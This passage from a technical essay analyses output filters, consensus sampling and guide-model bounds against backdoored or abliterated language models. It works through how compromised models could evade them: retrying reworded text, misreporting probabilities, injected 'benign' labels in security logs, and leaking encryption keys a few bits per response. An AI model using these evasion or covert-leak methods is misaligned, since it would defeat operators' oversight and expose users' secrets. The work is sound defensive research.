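Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used Jev to screen requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that refused little on its own. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes. They blocked requests with a harm score of at least 0.5. This reduced the share of 720 harmful prompts that Qwen answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 1.2% to 10.8%.

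Nearly all of this protection came from Jev. It blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, and the model answered 17 of the remaining 22. A model that refused nothing would have answered all 22, or 3.1% of the total. On plainly worded requests, therefore, a good filter can almost replace the model's own refusals. The contrast with the 28–30 blocks in Zhang and colleagues' test suggests that the result depends heavily on whether attackers disguise their requests, though the filters and prompts also differ.

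"Answered" means only that a reply reached the user and contained none of 14 refusal patterns. One of the researchers read 40 such replies from the unfiltered model and found 34 harmful and six safe.

The study also includes a small test of output filtering, in which Jev blocked requests with scores of 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 straight to the model. For requests in between, the model wrote a reply and Jev checked it without the original question. Jev checked 79 replies and blocked 13, seven of them harmful and six safe. This lowered the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 and raised the number of harmless ones refused from four to ten.

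A single threshold on requests did slightly better than this more elaborate setup. At 0.765, it refused the same 4.0% of harmless prompts and let the model answer 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with 5.6%. Retuning all three thresholds put the elaborate setup ahead, with 3.9% answered, but the advantage did not carry over to a separate set of prompts. Wrongful refusals in that set also reached 14%, although the researchers had chosen thresholds that kept them to 10% on the tuning data.

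Output filters are still useful despite these results. A filter on requests can't help when a harmless request leads to a harmful reply, as may happen with a backdoor. It may also miss an injection if it reads only the user's message and not the documents the agent opens later.

### Filters on models that no longer refuse

Few published studies directly test an output filter on an abliterated model, but one small experiment comes close. A developer removed the refusal direction from Falcon3-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. The modified model complied with 94 of 100 harmful prompts, up from 2 before the change. The developer then screened the same prompts with a second, unmodified copy of the model. The screen first compared 36 of the copy's activation values with a pattern typical of harmful prompts. If the result was suspicious, the copy wrote a verdict. Together,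 the two steps blocked 99 of the 100 prompts.

The experiment supports the idea that a separate check survives the loss of refusals, but it differs from the case that matters here in several ways:

- The developer ablated the activations while the model ran and left the stored weights unchanged.
- The screen checked prompts, not outputs. Its result would have been the same whatever the ablated model wrote.
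- The developer didn't test it against prompts designed to evade it. The training and test prompts came from the same collections, which makes the task easier.

An operator who has an unmodified copy of the model could just serve that copy. The arrangement makes most sense for someone who wants fewer refusals in general but needs a few topics to stay blocked.

Studies of abliteration provide indirect evidence about output filters, because they often grade the edited models' outputs with the same classifiers that operators use as filters. *Centered Ablation* (2026) compares the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard on text from an ablated Gemma-2-9B. The two agreed on fluent outputs. But on 120 outputs that the edit had reduced to broken text, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% harmful, while Llama Guard labeled 98.3% harmful.

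A badly edited model can produce nonsense, so a filter could look nearly perfect or nearly useless on its outputs depending only on how the filter classifies nonsense. A fair test would count fluent outputs separately. Agreement between two classifiers doesn't show that either is right, and Young notes that WildGuard hasn't been validated against human labels on edited models' outputs.

Training data is one reason to expect output filters to cope well with abliterated models. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on replies from a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse. An abliterated model's replies probably resemble those examples more closely than a healthy model's replies do. A simple, direct test would be to run the same harmful requests through a model and its abliterated copy, put the same output filter behind both, and have people grade every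 fluent reply that gets through.

### Repeated attempts

Even a filter that rarely misses will miss eventually. If each attempt gets past it with probability m, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one miss in n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a filter misses 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% for ten attempts and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for a hundred. At ten attempts a second, a hundred take ten seconds. To keep the probability of any miss in a hundred attempts below 1%, the operator would need a filter that misses about one attempt in 10,000.

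Real attempts are not independent. If the filter always gives the same text the same score, a model that resends a blocked text will be blocked again, so it does worse than the formula predicts. A model that changes its wording after each block may do much better.

A low average miss rate does not limit the worst case. The measured miss rate is the share of harmful texts in a test set that score below the filter's threshold. If even one harmful text scores below it, a model can get through every time by producing that text, so a filter that misses 1% of harmful texts in testing can miss 100% in an attack. When token probabilities are adversarial, the operator has to assume the higher figure unless someone can show that no harmful text scores below the threshold. Nobody has shown this for a learned filter, and Ball and colleagues prove that in some settings no efficient filter can catch every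 harmful text.

An abliterated model won't search for gaps in the filter, but its user may find them by rewording prompts. A backdoored model is more dangerous if the attacker had a copy of the filter to train it against. Operators can make evasion harder by keeping the filter's weights and scores private, and by ending a session after a block instead of letting the model retry. Ending sessions limits the attempts in each one but not the total, because the same compromised weights may serve thousands of sessions.

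Evading a filter can also make the output less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that had worked against the earlier filters reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But these attacks pushed a normal model into an unfamiliar way of writing, and a model trained to write that way might lose less accuracy.

Even imperfect filters can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success when the attacker needs many successes in a row. In a simplified model by Sharma and colleagues, each step of a 50-step scientific process succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% with partial help. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that someone facing the filters gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of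 completing all 50 steps is about 7.7% without the filters (0.95⁵⁰) and about one in 470,000 with them (0.77⁵⁰).

The model treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries, although a real attacker could often notice a mistake and ask again. Its figures also come from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Still, it shows why a filter with a known miss rate may be worth having against weapons development, where the attacker needs a long series of correct answers, but protects much less against a password leak, which takes only one miss.

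## The case for releasing only what trusted models would also produce

A learned filter has to recognise harm, so it may miss kinds of harm its developers didn't foresee. Comparison with trusted models doesn't require a definition of harm. The operator releases an output only if models believed to be uncompromised would have produced it with similar probability. If a backdoored model writes a security flaw into a program, uncompromised models would hardly ever have written the same flaw, so the check can reject the program even if nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

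The idea comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model trained without a particular protected work. Suppose the first model gives no output more than 2^k times the probability that the safe model gives it. Then for any set E of outputs,

p(E) ≤ 2^k · safe(E).

If E is the set of outputs substantially similar to a certain novel, the safe model would produce one of them only by a rare accident, and the first model can't produce one much more often. The number k limits, in bits, how far the two models may differ. A larger k lets more good answers through but weakens the bound.

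### A bound on any single response

Emde and colleagues apply this reasoning to chatbots that should stick to one subject. Their system, VALID, is the comparison with a small guide model described earlier. It releases a response y of N tokens only if the main model's probability L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability G(y), so k is now an allowance per token. Over T tries, this gives the bound

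M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y),

where M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system answers prompt x with y. The proof uses no property of L, so the bound also holds for altered weights.

Whether the bound is useful depends on G. For a response of N = 20 tokens with k = 3 and T = 1, 2^(kN) = 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

- If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) = 10⁻⁴⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻²².
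- If the guide gives each token 0.2, then G(y) ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ and the bound is about 12,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, this says nothing.

Each extra token multiplies the bound by 2^k times the guide's probability for that token. With k = 3, the bound shrinks as the output gets longer if the guide's typical probability is below 1/8 and grows if it is above 1/8.

The allowed ratio has to grow with the answer's length because small differences between uncompromised models compound with each token, so a fixed limit would reject nearly every long answer. If L assigns probability 0.1 to each token of a good answer and G assigns 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is 2¹⁰ after ten tokens and 2¹⁰⁰ after a hundred.

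### All forbidden responses together

The bound applies to one exact string, but an attacker can usually use many different wordings. If each forbidden response has a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 paraphrases would serve the attacker equally well, the bounds add up to 0.1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the sum over all forbidden responses, because their number grows exponentially with length and the set is impossible to describe precisely, so they report the worst bound on a finite test set.

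The bounds for all forbidden responses of length N add up to T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide produces any of them. With N = 20 and k = 3, this total is below 1 only if the guide produces one of them less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and no operator can test for that. The lack of a useful limit on the total matters most when an attacker has trained the weights, because such a model could spread its probability over many forbidden responses and keep each one within its own limit.

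### A guide for medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guides had 34 to 184 million parameters, and the main models had two to eight billion. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain text, 95% of out-of-domain samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests.

In the medical test, the researchers also compared each bound with the unprotected model's probability of producing the same out-of-domain text after an ordinary prompt. For 99% of samples, the bound was at least a million times lower. The median difference was 24 orders of magnitude.

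Tighter bounds reduce the number of correct answers. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the main model chose the right option and VALID would also have released the full reference answer.

| Worst bound on the forbidden test set | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

An operator who needs about 10⁻⁹, as in the planning example of ten requests a second, would probably end up nearer the lowest score.

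The main model is still needed because the guide answers much less well. The guide only has to tell in-domain text from other text, which a small model can do, but this also makes it a poor judge of whether an answer is right. Emde and colleagues say it may not distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. If a backdoored medical model recommended ten times the correct dose, VALID would probably release the answer because it would still be medical text.

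The guide also never sees the prompt. This protects it from injected instructions, but it means the guide can't tell whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a report is due, and VALID might release the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

In the medical test, the researchers trained the guide on PubMedQA and then on the main model's own responses, which helps the guide learn the main model's style if that model is healthy. If the main model is backdoored, its responses could train the guide to accept what the attacker wants, so an operator who doubts the main model should train the guide on text from elsewhere.

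### Several models, one of them hostile

VALID needs a guide that the operator knows to be sound. An operator might instead have three capable models from different developers and no way to tell which of them is compromised. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that only requires some of the models to be sound. Given n models, of which the operator assumes at least s are sound, it works as follows:

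1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives y.
3. Release y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all n.
4. If y isn't released, start again. After R rounds without a release, abstain.

Suppose n = 3 and s = 2, and a compromised model gives some output a probability of 0.9 while the two sound models give it 10⁻⁶ each. The two smallest values average 10⁻⁶ and all three average about 0.3, so the system accepts the output with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the three models instead give an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.008, the two smallest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the system accepts it with a probability of 0.9.

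The guarantee follows from a cancellation. In any round, the system draws y with probability equal to the average over all n models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest values, which can't exceed the average over the s sound models. The same is true of the sum over any set U of unsafe outputs. Over R rounds,

q(U) ≤ R × (the average probability of U under the s safest models),

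where q(U) is the probability that the system releases something in U. Nobody has to know what U contains.

Unlike VALID's certificates, this bound covers all unsafe outputs together. Its multiplier is also far smaller, since R might be 4 whereas VALID's factor was 10¹⁸. But the system can release only what sound models would produce reasonably often. If one model is far better than the others, the system cannot distinguish its best answers from those of a hostile model and will usually discard both. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the exceptional model could also be the malicious one.

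The method suits backdoors well because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s models to get its output released reliably. That may be unlikely if the models come from different sources, but three fine-tuned copies of one downloaded model could all carry the same backdoor. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses a related safeguard in training. It splits the data into separate parts and trains an independent model on each, so a poisoned document in one part affects only one model.

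Injected text is harder to catch because all the models read it. If the line in the vendor's document leads all three to send internal data, their outputs match and the system releases the email. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. Vyas and colleagues describe a harmless version in which a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model prints it too, so comparing the models shows nothing unusual.

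### How much a response can leak

A compromised model might hide a secret, such as a customer's card number, in an ordinary-looking text or image, where inspection may be unable to find it. Consensus sampling limits this kind of leak. Kalai and colleagues prove that the system behaves exactly as if it had drawn R candidates from the average of the sound models and then let the hostile models choose which to release, or whether to abstain. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so a response can carry at most

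log₂(R + 1)

bits beyond whatever the sound models would reveal themselves.

With R = 3, the limit is two bits per response, so a 67-bit secret could leak in 34 responses, which takes under four seconds at ten responses a second. An operator would need to limit the number of responses from any session that holds a secret. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) finds the same gap in the copyright guarantee that inspired the method. That guarantee holds for a single prompt chosen independently of the training data but gives no assurance across many prompts.

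Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. One of three sources hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's images. Picking a source at random would therefore leak a number a third of the time. With consensus sampling and s = 2, the system released no such image for any of the 30 prompts at any setting (95% interval 0–12%). It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

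The test was easy in two ways. The hostile source gave probability 1 to its own image, which made it as conspicuous as possible, and the other two sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Even then, the acceptance rule implies that half of all rounds should fail, because a third of draws come from the hostile source and almost never pass, while an ordinary image passes three times in four. The results fit the predicted abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, given that there were only 30 prompts.

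The researchers also ran a more abstract test with strings of 64 random bits, in which the hostile source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones. The theory predicts this because a sound source matches a one-bit secret half the time by chance.

### The probabilities have to be the real ones

Kalai and colleagues assume that the system can sample from each model and compute the true probability of any output. They don't work through what happens if a hostile model can misreport that probability, but the result follows from their acceptance rule. For example, the system might receive a value of 0 for the earlier output, which the compromised model really produces with probability 0.9.

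| | Values the system uses | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.9, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| False report | 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.67 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.75 |

The system still draws the output 30% of the time, because it picks the hostile model in one round out of three. It now releases the output in 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5% of rounds, although the guaranteed maximum was one in a million. The cancellation in the proof fails because the acceptance rule no longer uses the average that the system draws from. VALID has the same weakness, since a falsely low value for L(y|x) lets any response pass.

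The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities from the same scores it samples from. If it runs all the models itself, compromised weights can't make the probabilities wrong, because the operator's engine uses the scores they produce both to draw the tokens and to calculate the probability of the result. This no longer holds if the attacker can reach the engine, or if a company that hosts one of the models returns a text with its own figure for the text's probability. An operator combining closed models from several companies has to trust each company's figures, which is awkward when the reason for combining them is that one may be compromised.

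An operator can also break this condition by accident. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), which computes likelihood ratios between language models, notes that the probability formula has to match the sampling method. Suppose an engine always takes the highest-scoring token but calculates probabilities as if it had sampled at random. If each of 20 tokens has a calculated probability of 0.5, the engine reports a probability of about 10⁻⁶ for a response it was certain to produce.

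Numerical shortcuts can cause similar problems. The same paper limits the logarithm of its ratio to between −50 and 50 so that later calculations don't overflow. The limit is harmless there, but 50 in natural logarithms is about 72 bits, so if an operator copied it into VALID with k = 3, every response longer than 24 tokens would pass.

A further difficulty is that models may divide text into tokens differently, so their token probabilities don't refer to the same units. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) solve this for their own method by converting each model's token probabilities into next-byte probabilities. A token of English is about four bytes, so generation takes roughly four times as many steps.

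### When sound models rarely agree

The main objection to consensus sampling is that it may hardly ever answer. How often it does depends on overlap. For each possible output, take the smaller of the probabilities that two sound models give it, and add these up over all outputs. The total, Δ, is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same thing. With three models, two of them sound, Kalai and colleagues prove that the system abstains with probability of at most

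(1 − Δ/2)^R.

If Δ = 0.2, the bound on the abstention probability is 0.9^R, so the operator needs R = 44 to guarantee abstention below 1%. The risk bound is then 44 times the sound models' average risk, and each response can leak up to 5.5 bits.

Long texts can have far less overlap. Suppose two sound models differ only in how they choose between two interchangeable punctuation marks, with one using the first mark 60% of the time and the other using it 40% of the time. After 200 independent choices, the overlap is at most 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7%. If the third model is hostile and gives no probability to anything the other two write, the system needs more than 500 rounds to reduce abstention to 1%. Each round requires generating a full response and scoring it with all three models.

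Real models may overlap more than this, because a good model tends to continue the conventions already in a text. But Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas's team found little overlap even between language models trained by identical methods. Kalai's group regards low overlap as the next research problem, not a reason to abandon the approach.

Overlap is much higher when there are few acceptable outputs. The payment decision from the discussion of constrained decoding has only two, "allow" and "deny", and the mask could not stop a compromised model from allowing a fraudulent payment. Suppose two sound models would each allow it 5% of the time and a compromised one 99% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling denies the payment 88.5% of the time, allows it 9.2% of the time and abstains 2.3% of the time. The compromised model therefore raises the chance of approval from 5% to about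 9%, compared with 99% if the operator relied on that model alone.

For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to make the models' outputs more alike. A small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write every answer, while the large models supply short hints or check that the finished answer is valid. The hints would have to be short for the same reason as the messages from a quarantined model. The operator could also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. The system would then abstain much less, but the risk bound would rise by the same factor, and each response could leak L more bits.

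Other work avoids abstention by blending the models at every token. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) combines two models so that the text remains about equally likely under both, which prevents either from reciting what only it has memorised. He and colleagues use one risky model and one safe one. At each step, they choose the distribution closest to the risky model's among those within a set divergence from the safe model's. The solution has the form

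p*(v) ∝ p_safe(v)^w · p_risky(v)^(1−w),

where the weight w rises when the two models disagree more than the budget allows. On tests of copying from novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap between the risky model and the safe one, with nearly the original fluency and factual accuracy. When a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters accompanied a risky one with 70 billion, generation cost about 1.1 times as much.

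These are good results for copyright, where the risky model has memorised too much but isn't working against the operator. The guarantee is weaker against a hostile model. He et al. mainly limit KL divergence, which is an average over outputs. Vyas et al. can turn a limit on this average into a limit on the probability of a bad event only if the log-ratio between the models is rarely far from its mean. An attacker who controls the probabilities has no reason to satisfy that condition. He et al. show that their method also works with the stricter measure used in VALID, which limits the largest ratio. But the total allowance still grows with the maximum length of the text, and unused allowance carries over from one token to the next.

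### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and doing badly when hostile models collude. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the unsafe models and can make them assign any probabilities. Its alternative, reliable consensus sampling, begins with the same R rounds but records each rejected output and its acceptance probability. If every round fails, a "trace phase" takes up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose n − s largest model probabilities have the greatest sum.

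The paper bounds the risk by

R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U).

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the sound models, Z is the chance that a round succeeds, and ρ(U) is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The first term is essentially the bound for ordinary consensus sampling. The paper treats the second as negligible because (1 − Z)^R, the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, shrinks as R grows. In the paper's tests, however, that rate was between 72% and 83%, so the trace phase would have chosen most of the answers, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about their safety.

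The tests simulated groups of models with probabilities based on three Qwen models, and altered those probabilities to represent the attacker's models. The "safe rate" is the share of runs in which a sound model wrote the final response, whether or not the response was harmful. Abstentions lower this rate, which makes ordinary consensus sampling look worse than it is. The share of runs in which the system released a hostile model's response is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

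| Hostile models | Ordinary: abstained | Ordinary: sound model's output | Ordinary: hostile model's output | Reliable: sound model's output | Reliable: hostile model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 71.8% | 20.4% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 72.5% | 15.8% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 83.0% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Reliable consensus sampling gives far more usable answers, but it releases about twice as many hostile outputs in the first and third settings. The colluding models seriously damaged the ordinary method. It gave few answers in that setting, and more than 90% of them came from hostile models. This is compatible with the method's guarantee, which limits how often unsafe outputs appear relative to sound models but doesn't promise that most answers will come from sound models.

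The trace phase can also favour the wrong output. If R is no larger than s, every rejected output reaches the final choice. With three models and s = 2, the "n − s largest probabilities" are only the largest one, so an output to which a hostile model assigns a probability of 0.9 beats any output to which all three models assign a moderate probability.

An extension uses feedback on released responses. If someone later finds that a response was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, this picked out an unsafe model about 90% of the time. It can't help with harms that nobody discovers. The paper adds that models must not be able to deny or change the probabilities they reported, and suggests recording them on a blockchain. This would prevent later changes, but it wouldn't stop a model from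 reporting false probabilities in the first place.

For models available only as hosted services, the paper suggests replacing probabilities with a score that each model gives to each candidate output. A compromised model can then give any output any score, so the proof no longer applies. An operator who can't accept frequent abstention could send a fixed reply that no model wrote when the system abstains, such as a message that a member of staff will answer. This leaves the bound of ordinary consensus sampling intact.

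## The case that outside checks cannot be enough

Sceptics accept that output-side controls stop some attacks but argue that all such controls share a limit. A check outside the model can enforce a rule or estimate a risk, but the harm depends on what the output means and what happens after its release. A valid output can be wrong, a permitted output can carry hidden information, and telling harmful outputs from harmless ones can take more computation than any filter can perform. They conclude that the model itself has to be safe.

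### Wrong answers in the right format

Companies search logs of their network activity for signs of attack, and some now use a language model to sort the entries. Attackers write part of what this model reads, because the logs record the web addresses, user names and other text they send.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o-mini in this role on synthetic logs. Each test paired one defence with one injection strategy and used 120 malicious entries with planted text and 80 harmless entries without it. The strictest defence marked the log text as untrusted in the prompt and limited the model's answer to "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". Even then, false claims of authority made the model label 33% of the malicious entries as benign. Another strategy succeeded 16% of the time, and two others never did.

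The fixed format could not prevent this, because "benign" has to be one of the permitted answers. Most entries in a real log are harmless, and a tool that could never label them harmless would save analysts little work. To disallow "benign" only for malicious entries, the operators would already have to know which entries were malicious, but they are using the model to find that out.

The 33% figure comes from a model with ordinary weights, which often resisted the planted text. A backdoored model could answer "benign" for every entry its attacker wants to hide, so an operator who doesn't trust the weights should plan for a rate of 100%.

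Limiting the answers may even have helped the attacker. When the researchers marked the log text as untrusted but set no limit, the same strategy succeeded only 15% of the time, a gap larger than the sampling error of 7 to 9 points. They suggest that a false claim of authority makes the model choose "benign" more often when it has few labels to choose from. But they applied the limit after the model had written its answer, so the limit alone can't have changed how the model weighed the evidence. Differences in the prompt, or in how the code turned answers into labels, may explain part of the increase.

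Without defences, one strategy made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of its summaries. Limiting the model to prepared templates cut this to 38%. The rate didn't fall further because some of the templates were reassuring and the model could still choose them.

Newer models may be harder to mislead. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a similar test in which planted text filled every field the attacker could write in the attack's own events. The text did not cause Gemini 4 to close any cases. It caused a weaker model, flash-lite, to close one case but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. About 10% of verdicts flipped regardless of the text, so a single case means little. The paper also calls fixed strings like these a weak test. An attacker who has altered the model's weights doesn't need to mislead it with planted text.

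The best reply is to limit what a wrong label can do. Pandey and Bhujang advise operators not to let a model recommend inaction unless explicit, machine-checkable evidence supports it. An operator could go further and remove "benign" from the labels the model may use. Ordinary detection rules would fill the analysts' queue, and the model could move alerts up the queue but never remove them. A hostile model could then fail to move an alert up, leaving the analysts no worse off than without the model, or move too many up, which they would soon notice. However, the operator would lose most of the labour savings.

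This works only when the operator can tolerate one kind of error. A false alert wastes time, but a medical dose can be dangerously high or low. In free text, nearly any sentence can be wrong, like the false pressure report that the action monitors let through.

### How much a permitted output can hide

Suppose a compromised model has access to a 128-bit encryption key, and an accomplice can see its answers. If the model can choose freely among M permitted values, each answer can carry up to log₂ M bits, which is 3 bits for eight values. The model can then leak the whole key in 43 answers (128/3, rounded up), which takes just over four seconds at ten answers a second.

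| Permitted output | Most bits per response | Responses needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 1 | 128 |
| One of 8 values | 3 | 43 |
| One of 1,000 values | 10.0 | 13 |
| 300 unconstrained tokens | about 5,100 | 1 |

The last row gives an upper limit, because most sequences of 300 tokens are gibberish that a reader would notice. Readable text carries less information, but still far more than a choice among eight values.

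In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) argues that narrower syntax doesn't remove this kind of leak as long as the model can still choose between several valid outputs. He proposes a fixed rule for breaking ties. If a calendar agent may propose any of eight free slots, ordinary code can always take the earliest, so the choice no longer carries any information. In Tailor's strictest tests, a program trained to recover the hidden state did no better than guessing. The strictest mode also attaches a cryptographic proof to every message, which takes a median of 27.5 seconds.

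A tie-break rule works only when the options are equally good. If the model's job is to rate the severity of an alert from one to eight, a rule that picks the rating replaces the model. The operator therefore has to let the model choose, accept that each rating can leak up to three bits of information, and limit how many ratings an outsider can see.

Such a limit is easy to calculate because capacities add up. Tailor proves that if each message leaks at most b bits, given everything sent before it, T messages leak at most T × b. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination a budget of bits, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. With a budget of three bits an hour, sending the 43 responses would take almost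 two days, which may be long enough for the operator to replace the key.

Metere, who works for the vendor Enclawed, doesn't claim that leakage can reach zero, since a model can always convey one bit by sending a message or not. His monitor also has to estimate how much information a message might carry. It can do this exactly for a choice among eight values, but for free text the estimate is only as good as the set of hiding techniques the monitor accounts for.

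An operator's rules about what data an agent may use can also account for how much information the data can carry. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks output types this way, from true-or-false values to choices from a list to free text, which has no limit. A policy may let an agent act on a true-or-false answer from an untrusted document because the document can then influence the action by at most one bit. But one wrong bit in a log entry is enough to hide an attack.

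Data types that keep out injected instructions don't always prevent leaks. Jacob and colleagues let a quarantined model pass on integers, but a 39-digit integer field has more than 2¹²⁸ possible values, enough to encode an entire 128-bit key. An operator worried about leaks has to limit the field's range as well as its type.

### What current protections remove from free text

Free text needs a different defence, because nobody can list its permitted values. One option is to have a second, trusted model paraphrase each response, which destroys information that depends on the original wording. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested this in *StegoGuard-LM*. They hid messages in copies of 104 responses from two small open models, using one low-capacity and one high-capacity method, and counted how often paraphrasing stopped a receiver from recovering the complete message.

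| When the system rewrites | Low-capacity messages stopped | High-capacity messages stopped | Clean responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the response | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a detector with few false alarms flags the response | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriter worked almost every time it ran, but the stricter detector rarely triggered it for the low-capacity messages. These messages held only one to four bits each, so they changed the text very little. Even so, a 128-bit key would fit into 32 to 128 of them.

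The results count only complete messages, but a receiver who recovers part of a message may still learn something. After constant rewriting, the decoder for the high-capacity method returned a few bits, and 49.6% of them were correct, about what guessing would give. A better decoder might recover more. The attacks also came from a fixed set. In a small follow-up, an attacker who could switch methods after a failure delivered 67 bits over four rounds, compared with 40 for one who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

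Constant rewriting requires trusting a second model, which may alter facts in legitimate text. Dimgba and Williams measured the damage from rewriting only with automated scores, some of which came from the same model that did the rewriting. A rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves any information the meaning carries, such as which of eight recommendations a report makes.

Another protection checks whether the model would normally have produced a given response. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls the serving software and tries to smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary answers. A separate trusted server replays each response with the same random seed and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the information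 an attacker could send unnoticed to below 0.5%. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That delay matters much less for small secrets. If a 300-token email could carry 5,100 bits, 0.5% of its capacity would be about 25 bits, and a 128-bit key would need only six emails. The method also addresses only a hijacked server. If the model itself is compromised, replaying its backdoored weights produces the same leaking text, so the check finds nothing wrong.

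### Harm that no efficient filter can find

In their 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and that filters around an untrusted model therefore can't make it safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues revise the underlying theorems in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Both main results depend on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but can't be solved without a long series of steps.

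In the best-known kind of time-lock puzzle, the solver has to find the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. The only known way for an outsider to do this is to start with r and square it t times in a row, taking the remainder after each squaring. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The creator chose the two primes p and q whose product is n, so they can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

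Take p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 33.

- The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16.
- The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16.

With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the creator still needs only a moment, while the solver may need hours.

The proofs assume that solvers have no such shortcut. They also assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proofs need these functions because the puzzle has to pass for random data. Nobody has proved either assumption, but much of modern cryptography would fail without one-way functions.

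For input filters, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a way of hiding harmful requests in prompts that look innocent. Each request is concealed by a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter doesn't. Unlike the secret-key version described earlier, this result doesn't require the attacker to share anything with the model.

| | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
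| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the answer |
| The filter's computing power | Much less than the model's | May exceed the model's, within polynomial limits |
| Definition of harm | Any | One constructed for the proof |
| What has to solve the puzzle | The model | Whatever later uses the output |

The result about input filters doesn't apply if the operator gives the filter as much computing power as the model. This would be expensive, and the operator would have to trust a filter as capable as the model it guards. The result about output filters still applies with more computing power, because the puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run.

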